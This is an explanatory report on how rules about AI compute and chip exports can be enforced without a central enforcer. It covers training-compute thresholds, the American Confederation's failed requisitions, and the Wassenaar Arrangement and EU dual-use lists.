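# Enforcing AI Compute Rules Across Jurisdictions Without Central Enforcement Powers

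## What compute rules ask for and who can carry them out

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Governments now write rules about those chips and the training runs that use them. Often the body that writes a rule has no inspectors, courts or police where the chips are, so other governments have to carry out the rule. The central body is the institution that makes or administers a common rule for several jurisdictions. A member jurisdiction is a state or country that belongs to the arrangement and keeps its own courts, police and officials. The host government is the government of the place where the chips are, and it may have had no part in making the rule.

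### Why regulators reach for compute

Developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to build AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of the four to regulate. A large cluster is hard to hide because it uses so much power. For example, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. Chips are also easy to count, and each type has a known speed. Whoever holds a chip can shut other people out of it by disconnecting the network or the power. Nobody can do this with public data and algorithms, because anyone can copy them. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

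Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the process needs, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all high-bandwidth memory. A government with authority over one of these firms can slow the supply of chips to buyers on another continent, which is a large part of why chip rules can have effects far outside the jurisdiction that wrote them.

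Larger data centres are easier to detect. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but it matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, in a search that covered only large sites. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same total computing speed), but may miss smaller ones. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its owner is doing inside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more generally that policies built on compute assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

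### The arithmetic of a training run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total that a developer spends on training a model is its training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a method for estimating it. In the annex, the European Commission multiplies four quantities:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

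Peak speed is in FLOP per second and time is in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, puts at 20% to 60% for language models. Take 10,000 H100s with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second each, running at 40% utilisation for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds):

10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP

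That is just above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which European law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

With fewer chips, a training run takes proportionally longer. A quarter as many chips, 2,500, would reach the same total compute in 120 days, which is within the two to four months that the Joint Research Centre gives as the usual length of a leading run. A site too small to be detected reliably from orbit could therefore still cross the European threshold in a run of normal length.

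The four numbers also come from different sources. Sales records and a site inspection can establish how many chips there are and how fast they are. The operator's logs record how long the chips worked on one job, and how hard. A regulator with access to the developer's design documents can also check the result with a separate estimate. For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). Across 23 pairs of estimates, the Joint Research Centre found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way, so a developer who reports 1.03 × 10²⁵ in good faith may have used from about 0.72 to 1.33 × 10²⁵.

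### Duties, chip limits and caps

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty, licence requirement or ban applies. The work needed to enforce a threshold depends a good deal on which of these it triggers.

Where a threshold triggers duties, the developer may train the model but must notify an authority, test it or document its risks. The developer holds most of the information and gives it to the authority. If the developer fails to report, the authority can fine it months later and still get the report.

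Limits on who may receive chips apply before any training happens. Governments usually impose them through export licences, which give permission to send a controlled item to a given destination, user or use. The seller's government can enforce a licence at the point of sale or at the border. Once the chips have arrived, it can learn what became of them only through an end-use check, an inspection to confirm that the item is where the exporter said it would be and is being used as the exporter said. American controls on chips in data centres abroad face this limit. An end-use check normally needs the host government's consent.

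Several draft treaties propose a cap on training, which forbids runs above a given size. Filing late cannot undo a breach, because the model already exists by then, so an authority has to detect the run while it is under way and be able to stop it. It also has to know about every site large enough to host such a run. Koopmanschap and Barten start from this requirement, arguing that a control regime must cover every place with enough capacity to violate an agreement.

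All of these rules use compute as a stand-in for something harder to measure, usually the danger that a model poses. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how such rules fail when technology changes and the stand-in no longer tracks the rule's purpose. In an example from the Joint Research Centre, one stage of later training on a large open model took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly five orders of magnitude less than the model's total, yet techniques of this sort can noticeably improve particular abilities. Thresholds therefore need to be revised periodically, and somebody must have the authority to revise them for every member at once.

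### Five tasks, and who holds them

Besides making and revising the rule, somebody must monitor compliance, judge whether a breach has occurred, punish it, and pay for all of this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) divides the work into just rules, enforcement and verification, where verification means testing whether a party's declarations are true and complete. It argues that each fails without the others, because people ignore rules that nobody enforces, enforcement without verification invites covert evasion, and verification needs a clear rule to measure against. Judging and paying belong on the list too, because a central body may be unable to do one of them even when it can do everything else.

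Suppose the company with 10,000 H100s finishes its month of training and reports nothing. The chip vendor, the electricity supplier and any cloud provider involved may have records indicating that the run took place. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses using cloud providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers for a regulator. But the central body's power to demand those records can depend on the law of the member jurisdiction where the provider operates.

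Someone then has to decide whether the total exceeds the threshold. If the company also generated private training data with another model, the European Commission would add that computation to the total. The Joint Research Centre recommends leaving out the computation for such data where other developers could reuse it, though it concedes that a recital of the AI Act suggests counting it. If two services of the Commission can differ over this, national authorities judging separately could easily reach different decisions on the same training run. A decision against the company has little effect until a court with power over its assets collects the fine.

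A central body can take on almost any combination of these tasks. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes a possible international body that verifies how companies use their compute while national governments decide when to intervene. That would leave punishment to the member states. In other arrangements, the central body does little more than draft the rule.

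### Acting on companies or acting on governments

In direct enforcement, the central body itself investigates and penalises companies or individuals. In indirect enforcement, it requires or asks governments to do so. Indirect enforcement can fail in a second way, because the government responsible for a company that breaks the rule may do nothing. The central body therefore needs a remedy against governments as well as one against companies.

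A related distinction separates two kinds of union. In a confederation the centre acts mainly on the member governments, while in a federation the centre and the members each act directly on persons, within their own powers. A federation can still leave a particular law to its members to enforce, so the labels do not settle how any single rule works. Alexander Hamilton thought the difference between the two kinds of union decisive. In *Federalist No. 15*, one of the essays of 1787 and 1788 in favour of the American Constitution, he argued that a law without a penalty is only advice, and that courts can penalise a person who disobeys but only military force can penalise a state.

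Two powers do the most to spare a central body that choice. One is the power to tax, which lets the body raise revenue without asking members for it. Taxes pay for inspectors, laboratories and measuring equipment. They also fund rewards, such as grants to members that do their share of the checking, and the centre can stop a grant when the checking stops. A body that can't tax depends on contributions, and a member that dislikes inspection can pay late or not at all. The University of Louisville's *On the Defects in the Articles of Confederation* recounts that the Federalist essays attributed the early American union's unpaid foreign debts to errors in its structure.

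The commerce power is the power to regulate trade among members and with outsiders, including by closing a market, which makes exclusion a credible penalty. A company deciding whether to break a rule weighs the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, and losing a whole union's customers can be far worse than any fine one member would impose. The threat depends on a common policy, because if one member keeps its market open and goods or cloud services cross internal borders freely, the excluded company can sell to everybody through that member. The University of Louisville's *On International Trade and Commerce* notes that the American states had thirteen commercial policies before the Constitution, and that *Federalist No. 11* predicted a single government would use access to the American market to open foreign ones. A union that includes the main chip suppliers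 can also stop exporting chips, which matters even to a country that sells nothing to the union.

### Levers without taxes or trade

A body with neither power can still do several things:

- It can publish its findings, and leave customers, investors and other governments to react.
- It can refer a case to a stronger body, one able to order sanctions, though the outcome then depends on the politics of that body.
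- It can withhold benefits that it controls, such as technical help, shared research or a vote.
- It can authorise or oblige its members to apply penalties on its behalf.

The last two are what Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) call outcasting, which means denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation. In *Outcasting*, they argue that this is genuine law enforcement and that most international law relies on it. Their argument amounts to an answer to Hamilton, since outcasting needs neither a court with bailiffs nor an army. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, for instance, members must stop trading in the controlled substances with a state whose trading rights the parties have suspended.

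Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting fails where nobody detects the violation, has little effect on a state so isolated that it has few benefits left to lose, and works badly against powerful states. Antigua won a case against the United States at the World Trade Organization over internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Antigua, which got 58% of its imports from the United States, had not retaliated when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote.

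Their distinction between a boycott and an order that a ship stay in port also applies to chips. A boycott needs only the cooperation of the boycotters, while keeping a ship in port requires either the crew's obedience or force. Refusing to deliver the next consignment of chips is a boycott. Ordering a data centre to stop training on chips it already has is like holding the ship, and enforcing the order requires someone on site who can cut the power.

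### The pull of the least strict jurisdiction

Activity can move to wherever enforcement is weakest. A developer may build in a lenient country, or rent computing there and send the work over a network, in which case no chip crosses a border for customs to inspect. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI, applies it as one of four factors to nine areas of policy. The paper finds strong benefits from international rules on overseeing compute providers, and lower or mixed benefits from international rules on chip distribution.

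Governments also have a reason to wait for others to enforce the rules first, because one that enforces strictly may lose data centres and their tax revenue to a neighbour that does not. Uneven capacity, another of the paper's four factors, makes this problem harder to deal with. The central body may struggle to tell a member that has no trained inspectors from one that would rather not send them. Money and training may help the first member, but they are wasted on the second unless the central body or the other members can impose consequences for inaction.

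## The American Congress of 1781 to 1789, which could neither tax nor regulate trade

From 1781 to 1789 the United States was a confederation of thirteen states that had fought a war together and owed money for it. Their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, left Congress to pay the debt but gave it no direct power to tax and no power to regulate trade. Many decisions needed the votes of nine states, and an amendment needed all thirteen, as Teaching American History's *Articles of Confederation* explains.

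### How a requisition worked

Congress raised money by requisition, a demand on each state for a fixed sum. Ruppert (2015), in *Coercive Powers Amendment*, quotes Article VIII, which told the states to fill a common treasury in proportion to the value of their land. Congress still had no usable valuation of the land in 1783, so it set the quotas by estimate. The requisition of 2 August 1786, which the online archive Documenting the American South reproduces, went through these steps:

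1. Congress estimated the year's costs at $3,777,062. About $1.72 million was for foreign debt, $1.61 million for interest on domestic debt, and only $447,000 for running the government.
2. It divided the sum among the states. Virginia had the largest quota, about $646,000, and Georgia the smallest, about $40,000.
3. Each legislature had to pass its own taxes, and the state's own collectors had to gather them.
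4. Each state had to remit its quota by 1 January 1787. It owed about 57% in specie (gold and silver coin) and could pay the rest in indents, which were certificates that domestic creditors received in place of cash interest and could use to pay taxes.
5. The Treasury credited the state with whatever arrived.

Congress called this requisition "obligatory on the States". The nearest thing to a penalty was a clause requiring any state short of indents on 1 July 1787 to pay the difference in coin, but a state could leave that debt unpaid too. Congress also told its loan officers not to issue indents in a state until the legislature there had voted enough taxes. The officers often ignored this instruction, according to *The Power of the Purse* (Ferguson, 1961), a history of the period's public finance.

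### What the states paid

In October 1781 Congress asked the states for $8 million. An undated Treasury account in Documenting the American South credits them with paying $422,161, about 5%. The percentages below are calculated from the account's payments and balances.

| State | Quota ($) | Paid ($) | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | 216,684 | 37,785 | 17.4% |
| Pennsylvania | 1,120,794 | 107,925 | 9.6% |
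| New Jersey | 485,679 | 39,537 | 8.1% |
| Connecticut | 747,196 | 54,255 | 7.3% |
| Massachusetts | 1,306,996 | 92,246 | 7.1% |
| Maryland | 933,996 | 42,119 | 4.5% |
| Virginia | 1,307,594 | 35,710 | 2.7% |
| New York | 373,598 | 8,984 | 2.4% |
| New Hampshire | 373,598 | 3,000 | 0.8% |
| North Carolina | 622,677 | 0 | 0% |
| South Carolina | 373,598 | 0 | 0% |
| Delaware | 112,085 | 0 | 0% |
| Georgia | 24,905 | 0 | 0% |

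The zeros for South Carolina and Georgia are misleading, because both had supplied the southern army with provisions that the Treasury had not yet credited. The account must also be an early one, since Ferguson's figures imply that payments had reached about $1.33 million, a sixth of the $8 million, by April 1784. Congress asked the states again for $2.67 million of the unpaid balance in 1784 and for another $3 million of it in 1785.

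In 1786 the Board of Treasury sent the states a summary, also in Documenting the American South, showing that by 30 June 1786 they had paid $3.45 million, or 29% of the $11.98 million Congress had requested since September 1782. That total includes the requisition of August 1786, which no state could have paid by June. Without it, the share is 42%. The magazine Financial History (2017) puts compliance at roughly 50% in 1781 and 1782, which is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's figures for those years unless that estimate includes goods and services that the Treasury had not credited.

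The Board recorded that the states paid $1.33 million in coin up to the end of 1783, then $1.38 million in coin and $0.74 million in indents from January 1784 to June 1786. After deducting supplies credited to South Carolina as coin, it found that receipts in the second period had exceeded the cost of government by $39,032. This surplus was all that Congress had from the states in those two and a half years to put towards its foreign debts. Foreign loans had made up the shortfall in earlier years, according to a covering letter in Documenting the American South.

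Ferguson's figures for the later years cover only indents. The states paid in $29,901 of them in 1786, $370,257 in 1787 and $1,041,756 in 1788. His figure for 1786 does not match the Board's, and he warns that the Treasury records of the time are contradictory. Payments jumped after 1786 because Congress had been giving credit for indents only when coin came with them, and it dropped that condition in 1787. The states could then get credit for delivering indents alone, which they had been willing to do all along.

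### Why some states paid more than others

Part of the difference came from geography. New Jersey had no major port, and its people paid import duties to New York and Pennsylvania when they bought foreign goods. As *Righteous Anger at the Wicked States* (2005) recounts, New Jersey claimed that it had already paid enough through these duties and repudiated a requisition in full. The southern states complained that they could not collect enough indents to fill their quotas, because their citizens held few federal securities.

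The war also affected how much states contributed. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions* (2009) uses data on troop requisitions from 1775 to 1783 to test whether states contributed when the army was protecting their own interests or out of duty to the union. With one caveat, the results fit self-interest better. Hamilton had made the same observation in *Federalist No. 22*, writing that states near the fighting strained to fill their quotas while distant ones neglected theirs.

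Poverty only partly explains why the states failed to pay Congress. Massachusetts raised more than $4.3 million in taxes between 1780 and 1786, in coin, certificates and old paper money, mostly to pay its own debts. Dougherty (2000), in *The History of State Compliance*, finds that after the war the states were better able to raise money but less willing to send it to Congress. Cain and Dougherty (1999), in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, similarly conclude that the states could have funded a national army against the 1786–87 uprising of indebted Massachusetts farmers, but each had a reason to withhold its contribution.

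The way states collected taxes made matters worse. The Board of Treasury complained that states raised money for Congress and for themselves through the same taxes, and that the yield depended too much on the diligence of local collectors. A state could therefore miss its quota without having decided to withhold money.

### The free-rider calculation

An example with invented numbers shows the underlying problem. Suppose a union has 13 equal members. When one member enforces a common rule, it spends 5 and the union gains 30, shared equally among all members. The enforcing member's share is 30/13, or about 2.3. It would lose 2.7 by enforcing the rule, so it does nothing.

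If all thirteen enforced, each would receive 30, give up 5 and gain 25 net. But a member that stopped while the other twelve continued would receive 12 × 30/13, about 27.7, and give up nothing. Stopping makes a member better off by 2.7 whatever the others do. This is true for every member, so none of them enforces and they all get zero.

A member has reason to enforce if the expected penalty for failing to do so exceeds 2.7. If the central body detects half of all failures, the penalty itself has to exceed 5.4. The central body could instead pay each member slightly more than 2.7 to enforce. This would cost about 35 in total and bring the union a net gain of 325, but a central body that cannot tax would have to ask the members for the 35. A member that contributed 2.7 would be buying one more member's enforcement, which is worth only 2.3 to it. It would therefore keep its money, and the subsidy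 would fail for the same reason that enforcement did.

Some of the benefit can still be produced if members' shares are unequal. A member that receives more than a sixth of the 30 will act alone, because its share exceeds its cost of 5. If one member receives 20%, it gets 6 and acts, while the other twelve get 2 each and still do nothing. *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (Dougherty 2000) presents a more general theory, in which typically one state or none should contribute. A member with an equal share will also act if doing so brings it a private benefit of 3, which raises its return to 5.3. An army camped between a state and the enemy was a private benefit of this kind.

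Repetition could also help. If each member enforces only as long as all the others do, a member that stops gains 2.7 once and loses 25 in every later year. This works only if members can see who has stopped and can tell a shirker from a member that has run out of money. Oliver Ellsworth, a Connecticut delegate whom Dougherty quotes, described what happened without that assurance: states that had paid at first saw others leaving the burden to them and became equally remiss.

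### One state's refusal and the import duties

Congress knew that requisitions worked badly, so on 3 February 1781 it requested the power to collect duties on imports. Its officers could have collected these at the ports without waiting for each legislature to vote the money every year. All thirteen states had to agree. Rhode Island and Virginia were among the opponents, and the proposal had failed by December 1782.

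A second attempt, of 18 April 1783, made large concessions to the states. The text is in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024). Congress would charge fixed duties on goods such as rum, wine, tea and sugar, and 5% on most others. The duties would last 25 years at most and could pay only for war debts. Each state would appoint the collectors in its own ports, but only Congress could dismiss them. If a state appointed nobody within a month of receiving notice, Congress could appoint the collectors itself. The states were also to raise $1.5 million a year from other taxes. None of this would take effect until every state had agreed, and afterwards no state could withdraw on its own.

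Nine states voted for the plan in Congress and only Rhode Island voted against it. By mid-1786 every state except New York had granted the import duty in some form. New York then granted it too, but insisted on controlling the customs officers and letting merchants pay in the state's paper money. Congress refused, arguing that the other states would withdraw their consent if it accepted. It asked Governor George Clinton to reconvene the legislature, and he replied that he could do so only in an emergency.

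Pennsylvania was a second obstacle because it had made its consent depend on every other state granting the $1.5 million in supplementary taxes as well as the import duty. Congress sent two of its members, James Monroe and Rufus King, to ask for the import duty alone, but the legislature refused, citing its obligations to its own citizens, who held much of the federal debt. All thirteen states had approved the plan in some form, as Ferguson points out, but it never came into operation. A committee of Congress suggested that eleven states should be enough to approve a revenue plan, but under the Articles that change would itself have needed the approval of all thirteen.

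According to the Treasury's early account, Rhode Island, the lone opponent in 1783, had paid a larger share of its quota than any other state. Opposing a central tax and refusing to contribute were separate decisions.

### Trade bargaining and the broken peace treaty

Congress could make treaties but could not pass laws to protect American commerce, according to Historion's general history. After the war, Britain closed its West Indian ports to American ships. The obvious response was to restrict British ships in American ports until Britain gave way, but a state that did so alone sent British trade to its neighbours. In *Federalist No. 22*, reprinted by Project Gutenberg, Hamilton wrote that several states had tried separate restrictions and that every attempt had failed because the states did not act together. *The Annapolis Convention of 1786* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2019)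 adds that states were willing to negotiate their own foreign trade deals while penalising one another.

Congress also could not make the states comply with the peace treaty of 1783. It had promised Britain that creditors would meet no legal obstacle in collecting prewar debts. Several states kept laws that obstructed British creditors anyway, and Congress could neither strike down those laws nor punish the states. Britain, meanwhile, kept military posts on American territory that it had agreed to give up. Hamilton conceded in *Federalist No. 15* that the Americans could hardly protest with dignity until they had answered the charge that they had broken the treaty themselves.

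A foreign government that made an agreement with Congress therefore had to rely on thirteen state legislatures to honor it. Hamilton's Federalist No. 22 adds that each state had its own court of final appeal, so a treaty could be interpreted in thirteen different ways even if every judge acted in good faith.

### Hamilton's case against laws for governments

In No. 15 of *The Federalist Papers*, Hamilton wrote that the "great and radical vice" of the Confederation was legislating for states as bodies instead of for the individuals in them. He thought that only force could punish a state. In No. 16 he argued that Congress could not use force without a large army, and that if it had one, the first serious use would begin a civil war. He expected states that had also failed to pay to side with the accused, and thought foreign powers might join them.

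In March 1781 a committee that included James Madison proposed an amendment allowing Congress to use land and sea forces against a state that failed to meet its obligations, seize its citizens' ships and goods, and cut off its trade until it complied. The text is in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Amendment to Give Congress Coercive Power over the States and Their Citizens* (2024). Another committee replaced the proposal with a much milder report, which recommended that Congress be able to impose wartime embargoes of up to sixty days and that the states set aside particular taxes to meet their quotas.

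For enforcement generally, the most useful argument in No. 16 is that when a federal measure needs a state legislature to carry it out, the legislature can defeat it by not acting or by acting evasively. It can pass a weak law and call that compliance, and its citizens may not notice. When a federal law applies directly to people, a state can stop it only by obstructing it openly. Hamilton thought few legislatures would go so far, because the courts and the public would recognise what they were doing.

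Hamilton was less convincing about the range of penalties. *Federalist No. 15* presents courts and military force as the only means of enforcement, but in *Federalist No. 21* he complains that Congress could not punish disobedience with fines or by suspending privileges. A confederation could in principle do both. Congress's own foreign debts show that a threat short of war can work. After 1785, Congress stopped paying interest on its debt to France but kept paying the Dutch, because Dutch investors might lend again, while France was insolvent and unlikely to. Americans also feared that the Dutch would seize their ships.

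In Federalist No. 21, Hamilton also objected to quotas because land value and population are both poor measures of a state's wealth, so any fixed formula would overcharge some states and feed their resentment. He preferred taxes on consumption, which rise and fall with what people can afford to buy. The Constitution, which took effect in 1789, gave Congress the power to tax and to regulate commerce. In *Collective Action Federalism*, Cooter and Siegel interpret the Constitution's list of congressional powers as solutions to problems that the states could not solve separately.

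### How badly the system failed

The states paid Congress millions, although the free-rider argument alone implies that they should have paid almost nothing. Dougherty calls this a fundamental mystery of the period in *Defending the Articles of Confederation* (2001), a reply to the economist Russell Sobel, who denied that the states faced a collective action problem. The two also disagreed about what counts as evidence. A low rate of payment does not prove that the union had too little revenue, because Congress may have asked for more than its services were worth to the states.

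Ferguson judges that Congress was "poor but not desperate". Requisitions nearly covered the ordinary cost of government, and Congress had western land to sell. The states were also paying the common debt in their own way. By 1786 Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland had taken over nearly $9 million of federal securities, almost a third of the principal, by giving their citizens state securities in exchange or accepting federal ones as payment for land. New York's holdings entitled it to a yearly credit equal to its whole quota of indents. Taking over federal debt let a state look after its own voters and earn credit with Congress, so it had a reason of its own to contribute.

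*State Redemption of the Continental Dollar, 1779-1790* traces how many of Congress's wartime paper dollars each state collected and sent back to the Treasury for burning. From 1781 to 1789 the states as a whole stayed well ahead of the schedule Congress had set in 1779, although individual states varied a good deal. This was a lighter demand than a requisition in coin, because taxpayers could hand in depreciated paper much more easily than silver, but the states met it without coercion.

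*Righteous Anger at the Wicked States* presents the harsher view. It quotes the Board of Treasury, which concluded in June 1786 that there was no reasonable hope of paying the foreign debts from requisitions, and George Washington, who called requisitions "a perfect nihility". A review at History Cooperative objects that the states would probably have approved an import duty soon and that most Americans were not angry with their states.

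The two views are closer than they sound. The states did a good deal for the union when they could choose the method and keep the benefit at home, but much less when Congress needed coin for a purpose that no state had a particular reason to support. Foreign debt was the clearest example. Ferguson thought that transferring the debt to the states might have left Congress with little reason to claim larger powers, even though many creditors would have been paid.

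### A compute authority on the same terms

The points below are inferences from the American record about a hypothetical central body that would write rules on chips and training runs, depend on its members for money, and have no power over companies.

A body funded by quotas might be able to pay its staff and little else. If it budgeted $100 million and members paid 42%, as the states had before the call of August 1786, it would have to choose between salaries and equipment for inspecting data centres. The basis for the quotas would also cause trouble. If the cost were divided according to each member's stock of chips, which seems fair, every chip a member declared would raise its bill, so the way verification was funded would encourage false declarations.

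Members might well offer to inspect their own data centres instead of sending money, just as the American states preferred to pay their own creditors. Some would inspect properly, but the central body would still have to rely on reports it could not check. Counting those reports as full compliance would raise the compliance figures without improving the inspections.

**Inaction.** A member could adopt the common compute threshold in its own law and appoint nobody to enforce it, much like the evasive state legislatures Hamilton described. A company with an unreported training run would benefit. The central body would have a grievance against the government but could not bring a case against the company.

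Without a common policy on chips and cloud services, an outside supplier could bargain with the members one at a time. Also, if the body promised a chip-exporting country that its members would prevent resale, and one member allowed it, the exporter could withhold chips from all of them, as Britain held on to its posts.

A threshold that only unanimous consent could change would soon be out of date. Even if none refused outright, thirteen members could all accept a new threshold and still have no common rule, because each could attach its own conditions about who counts the operations or which companies are exempt.

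The import plan of 1783 contains one device worth copying. Members would name the inspectors for their own territory, but only the central body could dismiss them, and it could fill any post that a member left empty for a month. The central body would then have inspectors in each territory without needing its own police force. Every member would still have to agree to the arrangement once, and Congress never got unanimous agreement to the import duties.

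## Chip export lists agreed in common and licensed by each country

Governments control most trade in advanced chips and chipmaking machines by agreeing as a group on a list of sensitive goods, after which each member decides under its own law who may export them and to whom. The main group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose decisions are binding only politically, according to the WTO. This makes it weaker than the American Congress of the 1780s, which could at least call its requisitions obligatory.

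### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile from an American non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, describes it as the successor to COCOM, the Cold War committee through which 17 states restricted technology exports to the communist bloc. The arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Russia. Neither China nor Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is a member.

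Representatives of the Wassenaar Arrangement's members normally meet once a year in Vienna and change the list by consensus. Each government then adds new entries to its own law. Its licensing office decides export applications, and its customs officers and prosecutors deal with anyone who ships without a licence. Each state alone is responsible for permitting or refusing a sale, according to the Arrangement's website. So two members can apply the same entry to the same customer and reach opposite decisions.

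The small secretariat in Vienna supports meetings and the exchange of information. It has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. Central costs are low because each member pays for its own licensing and policing. Members report the licences they have refused, which warns the others about a buyer, but another member may still make the sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, notes that nobody reviews planned exports in advance or can veto them. A government that licenses carelessly risks little more than criticism from the other members.

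A state must have effective export controls to join, but the other members have little power over it afterward. The plenary makes all its decisions by consensus, so expelling a member would presumably need that member's consent.

This matters because of Russia. The trade lawyer Jasper Helder (2025), in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, writes that Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Even so, members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes in 2025, and dropped some on temperature sensors. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes incremental updates alongside a Russian veto on several additions. The chair's statement for 2025 mentions no change to the entries on chips or chipmaking equipment.

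Russia has also kept Montenegro out of the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*. *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), in the trade publication WorldECR, reports that American and European officials debated in January 2024 whether to exclude Russia or carry on without it, an idea called "Wassenaar minus one".

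If Russia vetoes a control, the other members can still impose it at home, so the veto does less damage than Rhode Island's refusal did to the American import duty. But members cannot require one another to impose the control, and governments that act separately tend to choose different thresholds and dates.

### The European Union's binding list

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its legal basis is the EU's power over external trade, the kind of commerce power that the American Congress lacked. Annex I lists the goods that need an export licence. The regulation applies directly, without national legislation, in all 27 member states, including Cyprus, the only one outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

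National authorities still grant the licences, inspect exporters and set penalties. The European Commission cannot fine a company for an illegal export, although it can fine AI developers under the AI Act. The EU rewrote its export control regulation in 2021 partly because of complaints that countries implemented it unevenly, and the new version created a mechanism for coordinating enforcement.

The Commission updates Annex I by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within two months. Either can extend that period by two months. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that the changes must reflect commitments member states have accepted under the international regimes or treaties. A Russian veto in Vienna therefore also delayed updates to the EU's list.

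In a white paper of January 2024 the Commission proposed a way round this. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed it that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement" (European Commission, 2025). The Commission then added the goods to Annex I in a separate "500 series" of EU-only entries. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List*, these include quantum computers and equipment for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns on chips. The entries took effect on 15 November 2025. The member states notified a second set on 15 April 2026, and it took effect on 20 November. So far the method has depended on all 27 member states agreeing, but it does not need Russia's agreement.

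The chip entries use total processing performance (TPP), a measure that also appears in American export rules. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Since 2025 the EU has required a licence to export chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. In 2026 it added data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 6 and needs a licence. If the designer increases the area to 600 square millimetres and keeps the same TPP, the density falls to 5 and the 2026 addition does not cover the chip.

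### What member states may add

A member state can also control goods outside Annex I for reasons of public security or human rights. Once the Commission has published a national list, other members may require licences for the same goods. In *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, the barrister Maya Lester (2026) reports that the lists published in July 2026 came from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Finland's list covers high-performance chips such as the graphics processors used for AI.

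Entries on national lists can also become part of the common list. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) records that the EU's 2025 update replaced most of Finland's earlier list. The table gives counts from the same document, which show how differently the 27 members use the regulation's optional powers.

| Optional control on goods outside Annex I | Members using it | Germany | Netherlands |
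|---|---|---|---|
| Licence when an exporter suspects a weapons-related or other restricted use | 15, and part of Belgium | No | No |
| Extra controls on brokers | 15 | No | Yes |
| Controls on technical assistance when the authorities warn the provider | 6, and part of Belgium | No | Yes |
| Controls for public security or human rights | 19 | Yes | Yes |

A company that merely suspects such a use needs a licence in Austria but not in Germany. Some of the variation reflects geography. Lithuania, for example, bans exports of a long list of goods, including integrated circuits and ball bearings, through its road crossings with Belarus and Russia.

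These differences in law reveal little about enforcement, because a control may have a large staff enforcing it or almost none. Outsiders can compare countries' export bans much more easily than their success in stopping banned exports. Wassenaar's 2025 statement mentions that members shared their experiences of licensing and enforcement, but it gives no figures on staff, inspections or prosecutions for any country.

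### Chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan

A few governments with similar aims have each written their own rules for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government has not allowed the Dutch company ASML to sell its EUV machines to China since 2019. In 2023 it extended its controls to ASML's best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use an older process, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). The government has since required licences for a wider range of advanced equipment through a national order, under the EU regulation's public-security clause. Japan put 23 types of chipmaking equipment under licence in July 2023.

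Both governments were following the United States, which had imposed its own controls in October 2022 and pressed them to do the same. According to the market research firm TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, the three countries still have different equipment lists, definitions of restricted customers and limits on maintenance. A Chinese company can therefore buy from the supplier whose government is most lenient.

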